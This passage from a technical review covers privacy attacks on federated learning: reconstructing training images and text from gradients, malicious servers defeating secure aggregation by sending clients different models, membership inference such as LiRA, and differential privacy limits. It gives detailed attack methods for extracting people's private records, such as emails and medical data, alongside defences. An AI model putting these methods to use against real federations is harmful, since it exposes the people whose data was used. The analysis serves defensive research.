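They then tested three object detectors, which find and label objects in an image: YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR. The client's update came from a single image, and the attacker knew the labels. In training mode, where batch normalisation uses the current image, all three attacks failed. The best random move beat the move towards the true image at 88% to 97% of the points tested. In inference mode, that share fell to zero for YOLOv8-nano, and the attack recovered faint but visible structure. The attack still failed on RetinaNet and DETR, but their shares of 68% and 91% suggest that RetinaNet came closer to leaking.

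Of five modern ImageNet classifiers, again tested with a single image, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T's successor, SwinV2-T, leaked little more than overall colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 produced noise. Adding a second image to the batch turned the Swin-T result into noise too. But both Swin models leaked accurate images when the researchers adapted their first layers to small pictures, so an operator who modifies a standard model cannot rely on test results for the original.

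Valadi and colleagues argue that the attacks failed because the gradients do not contain enough usable information. To support this, they started some attacks from a partly corrupted copy of the true image. With three models, the result was only as good as the copy the attack started from, while with the Swin models adapted to small pictures, the attack recovered the image from any starting point.

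This is good evidence about gradient matching, but weaker evidence about what the gradients contain. The ceiling on isolating records also looked like a limit on leakage until Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found a better way to use the same gradient. The probe also did not always predict whether the full attack would work. It found a clear direction towards the true image for small-picture versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, but both resisted the full attack. At ImageNet resolution, it gave every model the same score, whether or not the attack worked.

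The study used one target image per setting, and the researchers chose the ImageNet target because it leaked well from Swin-T, which may have favoured the other models. They also excluded attackers who use learned priors, meaning existing knowledge of what the clients' images tend to look like. An earlier attack called GradViT used statistics from a pretrained network as a prior and reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/16. The study also did not cover malicious servers or text.

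### Testing which words were in a text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, d, which is 768 in the small version of GPT-2. Gradient matching works poorly on text because an attacker cannot change a word slightly, the way they can change a pixel. But the vocabulary is finite, so the attacker can test every token in it.

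The test relies on the low rank of the gradient. As in SPEAR, a layer's weight gradient is a sum of errors multiplied by inputs, but here each token contributes one term. Suppose d is 3 and a text has two tokens, with the vectors (2, −1, 3) and (0, 1, 1). Every row of the gradient is a weighted sum of these two vectors, so all the rows lie in one plane. A token with the vector (1, 0, 0) lies outside that plane, so it cannot have been in the text.

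DAGER, published by Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues in 2024, applies this span test to the model's first attention layer, the part that relates tokens to each other, then uses the next layer to arrange the surviving tokens into sentences. It recovered batches of up to 128 sentences almost perfectly, far larger batches than earlier methods could handle. The test stops working once the number of tokens reaches d. If the text in the example had also contained (1, 0, 0), the rows would fill all three dimensions, and every token in the vocabulary would pass.

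Another method for mixed gradients, SOMP (Li and Li, 2026), uses a language model to propose sentences and repeatedly picks those whose gradients best explain the total. Both methods assume that the attacker is the server.

### A client that reconstructs other clients' text

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, moved the attack to an ordinary participant. Every client receives the shared weights before and after a round, so it can work out the average gradient G from the difference. If there are c clients and the attacker's own gradient is G_own, the average for the others is

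$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

One taxi firm could use the same subtraction to find the other's weight, and hiding individual updates would not prevent it in either case. Here, however, R mixes the data of several clients.

The attack then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker lists the tokens that occurred. In many models, the gradient of the table that turns tokens into vectors has non-zero rows only for those tokens, which is the leak that McMahan and colleagues described in their footnote.
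2. It builds candidate sentences one token at a time. The output layer's gradient records, for each token, roughly what the model's internal state was just before that token appeared. The attacker runs a partial sentence through the model and looks for tokens whose record resembles the resulting state. It also favours fluent text.
3. It calculates the gradient that each complete candidate would have produced, and accepts the candidate only if at least three of its tokens appear in R at a consistent strength.
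4. It subtracts the accepted sentences from R and starts again, much as in the cascading attack on images.

In one test, the first pass found 51 of 128 sentences, and subtraction raised the total to 100.

Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages that contained up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. On their smallest model, Pythia-160M, they used 128 snippets for each type of text, totalling 2,048 tokens, or 2.7 times the hidden dimension. The attack recovered 100 snippets of film reviews, 123 of emails from the energy company Enron and 117 of medical papers. The recovered emails contained names, phone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment. With 512 snippets and 8,192 tokens, recovery dropped to 8–15%.

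DAGER, SOMP and an older method recovered no complete sentence in the same tests, even below DAGER's limit. Counting only complete sentences is harsh on DAGER, which cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, so an otherwise perfect reconstruction counts as a failure. The researchers also had to write their own version of SOMP because they had no code from its authors.

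The attack works only if clients fine-tune the whole model and the server applies a plain average of their raw gradients. Some systems train only a small add-on instead. The full method also requires a model such as Pythia or GPT-J, whose blocks process attention and the remaining calculations side by side. It does not work on GPT-2 or Mistral, which perform them one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, but found none with 8,192 tokens. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

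The claimed 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence was in the training data, held for short film-review snippets but not for emails. Only 80% of the accepted text was correct for emails of up to 64 tokens, and 67% for emails of up to 96 tokens.

Clipping, a defence that caps the size of a gradient, made no difference, and the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. Adding random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. But the attack accepts a sentence only if the numbers match very closely, so this result does not rule out a version that tolerates some noise. Recovery also dropped to zero when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each part of the average before applying it. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.

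### What decides whether an attack succeeds

Whether training data can be rebuilt depends more on the model's architecture than on whether the data are pictures. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered almost 95% of a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs from a two-layer fully connected network, but Valadi and colleagues could not recover a recognisable picture from four of their five modern ImageNet models, even with a single photograph. Few operators would use a two-layer fully connected network for photographs, but such networks are common for tables, where the same attack recovered a full batch of 64 records. Tabular data in a small network may therefore be the most exposed of the realistic cases, even though tables are reputed to be safer. Text is also at risk because an attacker can test individual tokens and whole sentences, but so far the strongest results apply to one family of language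 models.

No batch size is safe for every system. Gradient matching on Swin-T failed when the batch held two images, but the attacks on fully connected layers separated more than a hundred records. The number of records those attacks can separate depends partly on the number of neurons, so widening a layer to improve accuracy may also make more records recoverable. Spreading the data over more clients does not necessarily help against an attacker who sees the average of their updates. When Shrikanth and colleagues combined 512 short sentences, recovery was 43.2% in the test that varied the number of clients and 40.8% in the test that varied how much text each client held.

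The largest gap in the evidence concerns updates computed over many local steps. The cascading attack and the tests on modern image models all use FedSGD's single gradient rather than FedAvg's many steps. Diana and colleagues tested their attack on a client with 1,024 census records. It recovered 804 of them after two local steps and about 259 after 40. It also began to accept false records, so its certificate was no longer reliable. The attack used 30 rounds and a server that altered the model, so an observer who follows the protocol would probably recover fewer records.

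Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery of training data did not change across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. Their equations assume that each client sends one gradient, calculated at the shared weights, so this result is surprising unless local training barely changed those weights. A test in which clients take hundreds of steps at normal learning rates would show whether the result holds for the way most federated systems train.

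## Does hiding individual updates stop a server that breaks the rules?

Most reconstruction attacks start from a single client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates and shows the server only their sum. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the standard version in 2017. The protocol works as specified, but the server still chooses the model that clients train, and a malicious server can use that choice to control what the sum reveals.

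### Masks that cancel

Clients hide their updates by adding random numbers, called masks, which cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a mask: 5 for clients 1 and 2, −2 for clients 1 and 3, and 3 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks applied | Sent to the server |
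|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +5 and −2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 and +3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | +2 and −3 | 0 |

The server sees 7, 5 and 0. They add up to 12, and so do the real updates.

Masks this small would still let the server make a good guess at the update. Real protocols choose each mask at random, with equal probability, from a large range of whole numbers, and let the arithmetic wrap around at the end of the range, as on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely, whatever the update was.

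The clients also need to agree on masks without revealing them to the server, which usually relays their messages. They use the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two parties each publish a number and then calculate a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. As *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) explains, this secret becomes the seed of a pseudo-random generator, a program that always produces the same random-looking sequence from the same seed. Two clients can therefore exchange short keys and each produce the same mask with five million entries.

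### Clients that drop out

If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server receives 7 and 5, which add up to 12. The actual updates from clients 1 and 2 add up to 11. The totals differ because the masks that these clients share with client 3 no longer cancel.

Each client prepares for this by splitting its secret key into shares and giving them to the other clients. Under Shamir's secret sharing, any t shares can rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. Clients 1 and 2 send the server their shares of client 3's key, and the server works out that the leftover masks are −2 and 3. It subtracts their total, 1, and gets 11.

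But client 3 may only have been slow. If its masked value of 0 arrives late, the server already knows its masks and can calculate that its update was 1. *FederBoost* (2020) points out that a dishonest server could learn a client's update in the same way by falsely claiming that the client had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a personal mask and splits the seed for that mask into shares too. If a client drops out, the other clients reveal their shares of its pairwise key, and if its update arrives, they reveal their shares of its personal seed instead. An honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client.

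The full protocol takes five exchanges, according to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022). Clients publish their keys, distribute the shares, send their masked updates, check that the server has been consistent, and help it remove the remaining masks. The clients abort if fewer than t of them remain.

### What the protocol costs and assumes

Generating masks takes the most computation. In the original protocol, every client shares a seed with every other client. With 1,000 clients and a model of five million weights, each client has to produce 1,000 masks, or five billion random numbers, to hide one update. If 50 clients drop out, the server has to recreate the masks that each shared with the 950 remaining clients, 47,500 in all.

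Bell and colleagues reduced this by having each client share seeds with only a few neighbours. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) states that the number of neighbours is proportional to the logarithm of the number of clients. Keys and shares add little to the traffic when an update has millions of entries, but the same paper notes that they make up most of it when an update has only 100. A few large organisations that reliably stay connected can use a much simpler version.

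The guarantee depends on how many clients collude with the server, because a colluding client will reveal both kinds of share. Suppose ten clients hold shares of a target's secrets, two of them collude, and six shares are enough to rebuild a secret. The server could tell four honest clients that the target had dropped out and the other four that it had not. With the colluders' shares, it would then have six shares of each secret. Requiring seven shares prevents this, but then the round fails if more than three of the ten clients drop out.

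A simpler way for the server to get around the protocol is to invent clients. If it makes up clients 2 and 3, it knows their updates are 7 and 1, and can subtract them from the total of 12 to find client 1's update. Secure aggregation cannot distinguish a real phone from a program imitating one, so someone other than the server has to verify that the participants are real. This is harder for phones than for a few companies.

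### Making single records stand out

A sum of gradients from several clients looks to an attacker like the gradient of one large batch. Ten clients with 30 records each are equivalent to a batch of 300. A server that can separate the records in a large batch therefore does not need the individual updates, although it may not know which client a record came from.

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robbing the Fed* by adding a fully connected layer with a ReLU to the front of the model. Its neurons all measure the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, but switch on at different thresholds. The thresholds sort the images into bins, and the server can recover exactly any image that is alone in its bin. The bins are like the slices in Diana and colleagues' later attack on tables.

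The server needs to know roughly how brightness is distributed, which it can estimate from a small sample of similar images. With 156 brightness bins in front of a ResNet-18, Fowl and colleagues expect the server to recover over half of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. Their formula treats every way of dividing the images among the bins as equally likely. If the images instead fall into bins independently, the expected share is about two-thirds.

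A server trying to recover only one record can attack a much larger sum. It can make a bin so narrow that only one record in 4,096 should fall into it. In a sum over 4,096 records, there is then about a 37% chance that exactly one does.

Boenisch and colleagues, whose attack recovered about half of a batch of 100, did not change the architecture. Their "trap weights" make each neuron switch on for about one record on average. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also adapted their cascading attack for a malicious server. The server sets the biases so that some neurons switch on for one record and others for several, which makes the cascade less likely to stall. This version recovered 98% of a batch of 300 in one round without any sample data.

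### Sending each client a different model

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, found a way for the server to recover a chosen client's entire update, however many others take part. It sends the target the normal model and sends everyone else a model whose gradient is always zero. For example, very negative biases can keep a layer's ReLU neurons switched off, so the weights feeding into them get no gradient.

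In the three-client example, client 1's update is still 4, but the updates of clients 2 and 3 become 0. With the same masks as before, the server receives 7, −2 and −1. These add up to 4, so the server learns client 1's update even though the masks worked correctly and every client followed the protocol. More local training does not prevent this, because a gradient of zero leaves the weights unchanged after any number of steps.

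The security proof for secure aggregation assumes that an attacker cannot influence honest clients' inputs. In federated learning, however, clients calculate their updates from a model the server sends them, so a malicious server can influence those inputs. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that even a perfect aggregation protocol would not stop this attack.

The server then has one client's update, as it would without secure aggregation, and still has to reconstruct the client's data from it. Reconstruction may fail if the client trained an ordinary image network for many steps. But the server can also send that client a model designed to leak its training data.

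A stealthier version of the attack changes only a few weights. The server alters the target's model so that, for example, two of its millions of weights have a non-zero gradient only if the batch has a chosen property or contains a chosen record. It makes the other clients produce zeros for those two weights, while the rest of the model trains normally. If the combined update is non-zero at those weights, the server learns that the target has the data it was looking for.

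### Attacks on low-rank fine-tuning

Many federations now start from a large pretrained model and train only a small addition to it. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a layer of 768 by 768 weights and a rank of 4, clients train 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Sending fewer numbers weakens some attacks. For example, DAGER's span test works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64.

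*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around this by having the server tamper with the pretrained model as well as the LoRA matrices. Language models add a vector to each token to mark its position in the text. The server replaces these vectors with ones that contain two very large entries, about 100 and −100, whose places in the vector depend on the token's position. It also sets the early layers to pass the tokens through unchanged.

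The gradient of each column of B is then a weighted sum of all the tokens. A token's weight depends on the product of two of its entries. This product has a magnitude of about 10,000 for the token at the position the column targets and usually below 1 for the others, so the targeted token dominates the sum. With a rank of 4, each layer reveals four tokens, so four layers reveal a 16-token text.

Sami and colleagues recovered such texts almost perfectly from three of the four language models in their main tests, and somewhat less well from the fourth, BERT-large. When a batch contains several texts, the server gets the average of the words at each position and looks for the vocabulary entries closest to it. This method recovered 98% to nearly 100% of the tokens from batches of eight texts, and 42% to 52% from batches of 64.

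To defeat secure aggregation, the server sends its malicious matrices to the target and matrices of zeros to everyone else. The gradient of A depends on B and the gradient of B depends on A, so clients that receive zeros for both return zero gradients and add nothing to the total. When the researchers targeted two clients at once, they recovered all the tokens from 16-token texts and 80% from 32-token texts. As expected, the results were the same with 25, 50, 75 and 100 clients.

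Adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 did not stop Sami and colleagues' attack, and neither did deleting the smallest 99% of gradient entries. Clipping the gradients to 1 stopped it, but that protection may not last, because the attack was not designed to withstand clipping and clipping did not affect Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on text.

LoRA alone also fails to protect images, according to *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's attack on vision transformers, the server tells clients to train the model's position markers along with the LoRA matrices, which gives the server the spatial information that LoRA would otherwise withhold. The attack assumes that the server can see individual updates.

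### Recovering images from deeper layers

In a standard image network, the fully connected layers come after the convolutions, so dividing gradients there recovers the layer's input activation rather than the original picture. Boenisch and colleagues therefore set the convolutions to pass the picture through unchanged. But the network's ReLUs still erase negative values, which make up about half of a normalised image.

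Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, reconstruct the missing half from the fact that photographs are compressible. A picture can be described by a list of frequencies, most of which are close to zero, as in a JPEG file. The server gives the first convolution random weights, so that each output mixes many pixels, and sets later convolutions to pass their input through. It separates the records in the fully connected layer with Fowl and colleagues' thresholds, then looks for the simplest list of frequencies α that explains each activation h:

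$$\tilde{\alpha} = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; \lVert \alpha \rVert_1 + \lVert h - \mu A\alpha - \mu b \rVert_2$$

The first term keeps most frequencies at zero. The second term measures how badly the candidate fits. In it, A converts frequencies into the first layer's outputs, b is the bias, and μ approximates the effect of the ReLU.

Gong and colleagues tested their attack on a small network with two convolutions, using batches of 256 photographs from CIFAR-10. The reconstructions scored 37 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity, where higher is better. Fowl and colleagues' method scored 15, but Gong and colleagues had not allowed it to add its own layer at the front of the network. Their own attack also worked on medical images of skin lesions, scoring 38 for batches of 256.

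The researchers then tested the attack against secure aggregation with ten clients. The server gave each client a different set of active convolutional filters and set the rest to zero, a technique from an earlier attack called LOKI. This put each client's gradients in a different part of the sum. The reconstructions scored 54 decibels for 320 images in total and 52 decibels for 640.

This technique uses up filters, which limits how many clients a server can attack at once. Gong and colleagues suggest three filters per client, but the network they describe has only 12 in its first layer, enough for four clients. They presumably used a wider network or fewer filters per client in this test. They also leave networks without a fully connected layer and ReLU to future work. For FedAvg with local batches of eight, they report about twice the score of Fowl and colleagues' method, but again on small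 networks.

### A client that manipulates its own updates

All these attacks require control of the server. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as often unrealistic. Operators usually keep servers in controlled environments, whereas clients are easier to compromise. Gong and colleagues disagree because even a temporary break-in could give an attacker enough access.

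Yue and colleagues studied a client that combines manipulated updates with gradient matching to reconstruct other clients' data. Its update becomes part of the average, so it can influence the weights that the others train in the next round, though less than a server that chooses the model itself.

Yue and colleagues report that common defences may not help and can even make things worse. Robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual updates but does not directly protect privacy, and the noise that clients add for privacy does not stop a malicious client. In some cases, a badly chosen defence improved the quality of reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with using none.

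Secure aggregation does not prevent this attack, because the client needs only the shared model, and the masks hide its manipulated update from the server. Hospitals and companies are probably more exposed than phone users, because each one has more influence on the model.

### What clients can check

The most direct defence against model inconsistency is to verify that all clients received the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. Clients could compare short fingerprints of their models, but a malicious server that relays the fingerprints might alter them. It is safer to generate each mask from both the shared seed and the fingerprint. Two clients with different models would then produce masks that do not cancel, and the server would get a meaningless total.

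This would stop the attacks of Pasquini and colleagues and the versions of MineGrad and ARES that defeat secure aggregation, but not a server that sends every client the same malicious model. For example, if 64 clients with one text each received MineGrad's malicious matrices, the sum of their updates would resemble the update from one batch of 64 texts. MineGrad recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens from a batch of that size. The server could no longer single out a client, but many of the texts' words would still leak.

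A check within one round also misses attacks that combine several rounds. Pasquini and colleagues describe one such attack by Lam and colleagues. The server keeps sending the same model and uses records of who took part in each round to separate the updates. The attack works only if clients return repeatedly and train on the same data each time, so it is more relevant to hospitals than to phones.

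Clients, or experts acting for them, can also inspect the model, but researchers disagree about how well this works. Fowl and colleagues argue that even a person examining the weights would struggle to find their added layer, because the server can shuffle the neurons and mix in ordinary ones. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi write that such attacks are often easy to detect from the changed architecture or conspicuous weights.

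MineGrad seems easy to detect, because a client could notice position markers with entries of 100, or a pair of LoRA matrices that are both zero and so can never learn. Sami and colleagues did not try to preserve the model's accuracy, and they leave a stealthier version to future work. But they argue that phones train in the background with nobody watching, and that the attack needs only one round. An alarm raised after the phone has sent its update would therefore come too late.

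A client can also check its own gradients because, unlike the server, it can calculate a separate gradient for each of its records and see whether part of its update comes almost entirely from one of them. But some records stand out even in an honestly trained network. Under secure aggregation, an attacker may also be looking for only one record in 4,096 across all clients, so most clients would see nothing unusual.

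*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to avoid detection. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder that separates one record from the rest. Without the decoder, a client has no obvious pattern to look for in the weights or the gradient. Checks for known patterns catch careless attackers, but passing them does not show that the model is safe.

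### What secure aggregation needs beside it

Secure aggregation is useful against an honest-but-curious server and against someone who steals the masked updates later. Because it mixes many clients' data, records are harder to reconstruct, and any record that leaks is harder to trace to its owner. The table shows which other measures are needed against a malicious server.

| What the server does | Does secure aggregation prevent it? | What else is needed |
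|---|---|---|
| Reads one client's update | Yes, if enough clients are honest | A high enough threshold |
| Fills the round with colluding or invented clients | No | Identity checks that the server does not control |
| Sends clients different models | No | Masks tied to the model's fingerprint |
| Sends everyone the same malicious model | No | Independent inspection, and noise |
| Reconstructs data from an honest sum | Not reliably | More clients per round, and noise |

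Attested hardware could replace some of these checks.

The clients have to add the noise, because a malicious server could leave it out. If every client caps the size of its update and adds a little noise before masking, the noise adds up in the sum. This also protects against model inconsistency, because a client that received a rigged model and calculated a gradient of zero still adds its noise, so the target's update stays hidden in the combined noise of the group. But if the server has invented the other clients, they add no noise, and only the target's own small share of noise protects its update.

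## What the trained model reveals, and what differential privacy guarantees

Even if nobody can read an update, the clients' records still shape the finished model, which leaves it open to membership inference, a test of whether someone's record was in the training data. A successful test may be harmless if the training data came from the general population. In the Swedish project, however, every training record would have belonged to a heart-failure patient, so a successful test would have revealed a diagnosis.

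### How a membership test works

Training lowers the loss on the records in the training set. If a record resembles many others, the model will predict it well whether or not it was in the set. But the model may predict an unusual record correctly only after training on it.

The simplest test guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier, using equal numbers of training pictures and new ones. The test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. Easy pictures get a low loss even from a model that wasn't trained on them.

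Carlini and colleagues therefore judged each record by its own standard. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts this to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
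3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that did not.
4. The attacker queries the real model and calculates how much better the first curve explains its answer than the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

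Suppose φ averages 4 for shadow models that saw an unusual record and 1 for those that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the real model gives 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 97%, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record, the averages might be 6 and 5.8, with the same standard deviation. If the real model gives 6, the probability is higher, at 99.8%, but the ratio is only 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership.

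Such a test has a true-positive rate, the share of members it finds, and a false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for one trained on CIFAR-100. The simple loss test found none. At 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2% and 11.2%.

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. With the CIFAR-10 figures and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would correctly identify 84 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members. At 0.001%, the attacker would identify 22 members and wrongly flag about one non-member. The stricter test finds fewer members, but the people it flags are nearly always members, which is why Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure.

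LiRA needs a lot of computing, but not a prohibitive amount. The main tests on CIFAR used 256 shadow models, each taking about six minutes to train. A version that needs less computing, because it trains all its shadow models before the attacker chooses a target, was at most 20% less successful at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### What a participant gains from seeing every round

A participant in a federation has the model's weights, and often several versions of them. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) is the classic study of what an attacker gains from this access. The attack calculates the gradient that a target record would produce. Training pushes the gradients of training records towards zero, so a small gradient suggests that the record was in the training data.

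The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, where 50% is chance. The federations had four participants. The outsider's figures come from separate experiments on centrally trained models, so comparisons with that column are only rough.

| Data and model | Outsider with the finished model | Participant who observes | Participant who interferes | Server that observes | Server that interferes |
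|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 85.1 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 87.3 |
| Texas hospital records | 63.0 | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 71.7 |
| Shopping records | 67.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |

A participant who only observed did better than the outsider on just one of the four models. The server gained much more because it saw each client's updates separately. On AlexNet, an observing participant was right 89% of the time in a federation of two but only 67% in a federation of five.

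Later rounds revealed more than early ones, when a model is still learning general patterns. The server's accuracy on AlexNet was 57% with five snapshots from the first 25 passes through the data, and 85% with snapshots from passes 100 to 300.

These results may overstate the danger, since the attackers already knew half of the training records and used them to build the test, but later tests are stronger. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes attacks that see only a model's answers as nearly as effective as attacks that use its weights, because a record's final loss is the best single clue. If so, an outsider with a good test may do almost as well as a participant who only observes.

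### How poisoning sharpens the test

A participant can interfere with training to find out whether another client has a particular record. In Nasr and colleagues' version of this attack, the participant changes the shared model to raise its loss on that record. If another client has the record, its next round of training sharply lowers the loss again, which doesn't happen otherwise.

*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) achieves a similar effect with wrong labels. The attacker trains on the target record with a false label and sends the resulting gradient. If the model still gives the correct label, another client probably has the record. To avoid detection, the attacker mixes in gradients from correctly labelled data until the malicious update differs from the honest updates no more than the honest updates differ from each other.

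With ordinary averaging and evenly distributed data, an observing attacker was right 58% of the time on CIFAR-10, while Mo and colleagues' attacker was right 91% of the time. On the Texas hospital records, the corresponding figures were 64% and 90%. The attacker in these tests could see the honest clients' updates, but without them, accuracy on the Texas records was still 84%.

These figures are for the best round, which a real attacker might not be able to identify, and for small simulated federations. The attack's accuracy fell as the number of clients rose from 8 to 30 with one attacker among them, so the result probably matters more for hospitals than for phones. Mo and colleagues also propose a defence that discards updates whose direction differs most from the rest. It reduced the attack's accuracy on the Texas records to 80%, but it requires the server to compare individual updates,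 which secure aggregation prevents.

### Measuring the risk to each patient

Average membership risk can look low while a few people are badly exposed. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured this risk separately for each patient in seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, eye scans, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records.

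For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore seen any given record and about 100 had not. They scored the record's risk as the probability that a model from the first group is more confident about it than a model from the second:

$$\text{AUC}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

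Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attacker can always tell. The unusual record in the earlier example would score 0.98 and the easy one 0.56. A patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, because identifying one record is enough.

Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. But in every dataset they were highly successful against a small group of patients, in some cases almost perfectly. Taking the highest of several noisy scores raises patients' scores somewhat, but not enough to explain scores close to 1, because with 200 models the sampling error of a score near 0.5 is about 0.04.

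Larger models put many more patients at risk. On the skin photographs, no patient scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest model. The share was about one in 10,000 with a larger model of the same type, one in 1,000 with a vision transformer and one in ten when that transformer used higher-resolution images. The largest increase in risk coincided with a large gain in diagnostic performance, so an operator who chose the smallest model would give up diagnostic performance. On one of the chest X-ray datasets, the risk also rose with model size, but the transformers were not the more accurate models.

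Knolle and colleagues then examined the 1% of records with the highest risk. In the emergency-department data, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared in this group 126% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of malignancy appeared about 13 times as often as expected, although the models predicted only breast density and never received a tumour label.

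Small groups tended to be more exposed, though the correlation with group size was only weak to moderate. This tendency fits the earlier explanation, since a model has fewer similar records to learn from for patients in small groups and so depends more on each one.

These scores are for a very well-equipped attacker. Knolle and colleagues also tried a more modest attack on two public chest X-ray models, using a single ready-made reference model and an ordinary computer, and it scored 0.61 and 0.65 on average. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals. Attacks were also less successful when the attacker had only part of a record, but some emergency patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

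Knolle and colleagues trained all the models centrally. They write that federated learning provides "no protection" because the attack targets the finished model, but they did not test this. The reasoning is sound for an outsider, since FedAvg also fits the model to the clients' records and averaging does not remove what the model has learned about them. The exact scores could be higher or lower under federated training. They also left out attackers with access to weights or updates, which they consider unrealistic in a careful deployment, but participants in a federation have the weights by design.

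In a Technical University of Munich press release (TUM, 2026), Knolle calls the danger to the most exposed patients "not a tolerable risk". The study recommends that privacy audits report risk for each person. The ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data, an easily computed warning sign from *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, would be of limited use in such audits. It tracks how well LiRA works overall, but as an average it cannot show an operator which patients are exposed.

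### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person. Let M be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they include one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

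With a small ε (epsilon), training on either of the two datasets produces any given model with nearly the same probability. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities can differ by only about 10%. The δ (delta) allows a small exception to this limit, but it must be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, because a procedure that published one random person's complete record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

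A limit on membership tests follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". If the person was in the data, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR). If not, it is the false-positive rate (FPR). Substituting these into the definition gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Applying the same argument to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR − δ), which matters when the first is above 100%. The table shows the highest true-positive rate that both limits allow when δ is small enough to ignore.

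| ε | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 3.0% |

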